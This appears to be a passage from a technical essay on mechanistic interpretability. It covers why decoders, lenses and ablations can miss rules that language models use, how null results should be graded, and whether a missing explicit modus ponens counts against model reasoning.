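A search in the right place can still fail if it uses the wrong decoder. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors, the averaged internal states that make a model perform a task, on 12 tasks in six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations, adding the vector worked although the logit lens could not read the right answer in any layer. The cut-off for both was 10 percent, and a lens reading counted as correct if the answer was among the top ten tokens. A probe with a hidden layer could read the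 answer in five of the ten combinations, but every decoder Nadaf tried failed in the other five.

The gap is most striking for naming a country's capital in Llama-3.1-8B, where the vector produced the right answer up to 88 percent of the time, but the lens had it in its top ten at most 5.6 percent of the time. Those lens results came from runs without the vector, in which the model may not have been working out the capital at all. But when Nadaf applied the lens to runs with the vector, the figure was still at most 7.8 percent. Part of the remaining gap may come from the scoring. After the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual scores for the next token, so it can't miss a capital that the model is about to write. But steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, while the lens test covered only the next token.

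The vectors themselves are better evidence that decoders can miss something the model uses. When Nadaf translated them into words, the result was mostly gibberish, even for vectors that worked over 90 percent of the time. The vectors seem to contain an instruction for the later layers, such as "give the past tense", but not the answer. An explicit modus ponens would also be an instruction of this kind, so a decoder that translates vectors into words might well miss it.

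Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, separate several reasons why such an instrument finds nothing. Their lens measures how a small change to the vector $h_v$ in one layer would affect the vector $h_t$ in a later layer, averaged over many texts:

$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right].$$

Multiplying a vector by $J_v$ maps it to the later layer, where the model's final step converts it into words. Wang and Reid applied the lens to Qwen3.6-27B and to two looped models, Ouro and Huginn, which run the same layers several times.

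In one experiment, the models had to retain lists of words, and the lens recovered only 0.7 to 2.4 words on average. A more sensitive readout of the same kind of state roughly doubled these numbers. Wang and Reid call the lens's figure a readout bound because it reflects how much the lens can extract, not how much the model holds.

In another experiment, researchers asked three models to think of something that the prompt did not name, and the lens found no trace of it in any of them. This is an "instrument blind spot". The lens is built from a state's influence on the output, so it cannot detect anything the model holds but is not currently using. It would likewise miss a stored rule on any prompt that gave the model no occasion to apply it.

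The remaining type of null result is a capability floor, where the model can't do the task. Wang and Reid replaced the intermediate concept in two-step questions, much as Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California. The answer changed as predicted in 52 percent of cases in Qwen but only 6 percent in Huginn. But Huginn answered only 28 percent of these questions correctly without any intervention, so there was little two-step reasoning to redirect. GPT-2 Medium's errors on simple syllogisms create the same difficulty when looking for a general rule in that model.

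### Components that hide each other's effects

Ablation can miss a rule when other components make up for the loss. If two heads can each carry out modus ponens, disabling only one changes nothing, and an experimenter who tests them separately will conclude that neither is necessary. Testing every pair of heads would find them, but Llama-3.1-8B has more than half a million pairs.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this kind of compensation in factual recall, where disabling one attention layer led another to contribute more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in models of several families and sizes when they disabled single heads. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and it sometimes more than made up for the lost effect.

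It is tempting to picture spare parts that switch on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the apparent repair was there all along. They studied how four models judge factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for over half of the effect. The researchers varied the signal from these core neurons, with $\lambda = 1$ for the intact signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal that belongs to the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later component $r$ then followed a straight line:

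$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Suppose a component has $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$. In the intact model it contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which counts against the right verdict. Without the core signal, it contributes 0.5. The component has only stopped opposing the core signal, though it looks as if it is compensating for the loss. If the core neurons contributed 4 directly, removing them lowers the total from 3 to 0.5, a fall of 2.5 that understates their direct contribution of 4.

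Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were negative. They chose components that promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", so the proportion may differ among other components. True backups may also exist alongside these counterweights. In either case, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

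The effect of a deletion also depends on how much is removed. In Ouro, Wang and Reid deleted the direction for one concept during the second of the model's four passes through its layers, and all 42 previously correct answers stayed correct. When they deleted ten directions at each position, only 6 did. Deleting ten directions for random words left at least 87 percent of answers intact, so the number of directions did not cause the damage. The later passes could apparently rebuild one missing concept but not ten.

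### Standards for claims and for nulls

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes that every positive result should beat a control that leaves out the variable in question and otherwise matches the test as closely as its construction allows, and that researchers should check and report any remaining differences. In one model, pushing activations along a direction for a misleading hint had a clear effect and easily beat a random direction. But a direction fitted in exactly the same way after scrambling the hint labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The standard is deliberately asymmetric, in that a failed search supports only the verdict "not established" for that intervention at that site and strength.

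This is a sensible default, but it treats careful and careless null results alike. A null result from a search with a measured power of 0.9 establishes more than one from a search whose power is unknown. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) comes closer to what is needed by requiring positive controls and adequate statistical power. Sion searched a model's activations for representations of how a path the model did not choose would have continued. The controls passed, and the decoder was right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing (p = 0.18). Sion does not conclude that such representations are absent.

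Other proposals mainly address positive claims. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for circuits that includes necessity, sufficiency, held-out data and stability across random seeds. None of these items tests whether the method would have found another kind of circuit. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends fixing numerical pass thresholds before the analysis, so that failures are "sharp instead of negotiable". For a negative result, the most useful number to fix in advance would be the smallest effect the search must be able to detect.

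### Grading the search for a router

Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for a part of the model that connects a true or false condition to the right output word, and the subspace they found worked for "dog" and "cat" but not for "fox" and "owl". On the scale above, this supports a restricted form of the claim that no part transfers. Their method searched for linear subspaces of up to eight dimensions at the last token, in one layer of each of three models, and none that it found worked with a new pair of unrelated words. Each model was tested on at least 462 items, so the near-zero result is not due to a small sample.

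It is unknown how reliably the search finds a general solution when one exists. The same subspace worked when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, so the test can detect transfer. But the search might still settle on a solution specific to two words even where a general one exists. Fitting two pairs at once made this less likely in one model. A better control would run the same search where a transferable state is known to exist. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Wessel found that the state for an ABA pattern worked equally well with entirely different words. If a subspace fitted on one set of words failed to transfer there, the failure on "fox" and "owl" would be very weak evidence against a general solution.

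A null result can easily depend on which heads are patched. In Gemma-3-12B, patching all the late heads together produced only 9 percent of the expected change in the answer, but patching ten selected heads produced 58 percent. Someone who had tried only the full set would have reported that these heads hardly matter.

The search does not rule out a single mechanism, because one set of heads could copy the right word from the solved examples whatever the words are. The models did follow the rule in the cases tested, answering 96 to 100 percent of the English base prompts correctly, though they may have learned it from the examples rather than from its statement. Thavarasa and Sukumar say only that routing is not modular "under these probes", and they list other sites, more word pairs and non-linear codes as untested. They describe the router as bound to particular words, which is fair for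 the direction they found but not yet established for the model as a whole.

### Why a reasoner need not store modus ponens

An old argument holds that a reasoner can do without an explicit modus ponens. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises about a triangle, A and B, but not the conclusion Z that follows from them. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, since Z follows from A, B and C only if one also accepts D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Each added statement requires another in the same way, so Achilles never gets the Tortoise to accept Z.

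According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, but philosophers now regard it as a classic. On a common reading, given in Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox*, premises are never enough without rules for drawing conclusions from them. In a remark quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, Peter Winch says that learning to infer "is learning to do something".

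Failing to find an explicit representation of modus ponens in a language model is not evidence against the model's ability to deduce. Even if the model stored the rule as a vector, some mechanism would have to combine it with the premises to produce the conclusion. If that mechanism also had to look up a rule first, it would need another mechanism, and so on. At some point, part of the network has to go from premises to conclusion without using a stored rule, just as a calculator's circuits add without stored laws of addition. A model could therefore deduce perfectly even if its only modus ponens were tacit, meaning built into how it computes rather than stored as a rule.

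Carroll's argument shows only that a reasoner can't consult every rule; it could still consult many. A model with a tacit modus ponens could store other rules as conditionals, such as "if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C", and apply them as it applies the rules in a prompt. It could even store modus ponens itself, if something else applied it. A programmer can write an interpreter that reads the rule from a file and follows it, so that editing the file changes the conclusions. The regress also starts only if the rule has to serve as another premise. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a state that switches a mechanism between modus ponens and some other pattern, although such a state would be explicit in the sense used here.

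So experiments are still needed to determine whether a network contains explicit rules. The argument also doesn't rebut evidence that a tacit rule is missing, since something has to draw the conclusions.

### Whether a missing rule counts against reasoning

People who doubt that language models really reason often appeal to the models' internal mechanisms. They argue that right answers are not enough, because a lookup table can give them too, and that reasoning requires a mechanism that responds to the form of an argument. Kim and colleagues, for example, denied that GPT-2 has abstract logical primitives because world knowledge interfered with its handling of syllogisms.

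Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take nearly the opposite approach and start from behavioural tests, though they would keep the internal methods. They write about beliefs, desires and intentions, but the argument also applies to reasoning. Researchers usually list the features that a mental state should have and then look for an internal state that has them. Friedman and Duede object that very different states can share those features. For example, a person may act on a claim for practical purposes without believing it, and a probe could find the same pattern there as in real belief. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes and see whether the behaviour changes.

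A model that looks up answers in a table and one that has a general mechanism may solve the same familiar problems, but they will differ on new ones, and examining their internals can help predict where. Langedijk's networks, for instance, seemed to learn a separate negation for each operator, and they failed when NOT was combined with an operator it had never appeared with in training. A missing tacit rule counts against a model's reasoning to the extent that it leads to such failures.

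The absence of one particular rule may not show whether a model reasons. A student who checks an argument with a truth table is surely reasoning, although no step of the method is modus ponens. The network that tested all 32 assignments did much the same. This method becomes impractical with more variables, which limits the network's reasoning but doesn't show that it fails to reason.

### Inspecting and editing a model rule by rule

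If a model's rules were explicit, someone could in principle list them, check them, and correct the wrong ones. This is already partly possible for rules stated in a prompt, because an experimenter can change the vectors for "A implies B" and the model will draw different conclusions. Tacit rules can't be listed this way, so to correct one, an engineer would have to alter the mechanism, which may have copies in several layers, as in the network that climbs trees, and may also serve other functions. Nguyen and colleagues found that many of the heads in their circuits take part in several steps of a proof. The heads that determine what the model writes next were often hubs that combined information for more than one kind of decision, so a change meant for one kind would probably affect the others.

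Some interventions could still be practical without a list of rules. Because the search for a general router failed, Thavarasa and Sukumar expect that changing a model's judgement of whether a condition holds will work across more prompts than changing its choice of output word. They also suggest monitoring that judgement before the model acts on it. If a model should block a request whenever a condition is met, a monitor could compare the judgement with whether the model blocked the request. This would catch a mismatch, but it would not reveal which rule the model had applied.

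Inspection also requires that different people get the same result. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether circuits could supply the evidence. Mahale ran one search tool on GPT-2 Small completing the sentence about Mary and John, using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. Fewer than half of the runs produced a claim about the circuit. Among those that did, 73.2 percent of pairs of runs led to different statements for the documentation. Fixing the size of the circuit and leaving that size out of the statement reduced this to 27.1 percent, so two competent analysts could still submit conflicting documentation for the same model.
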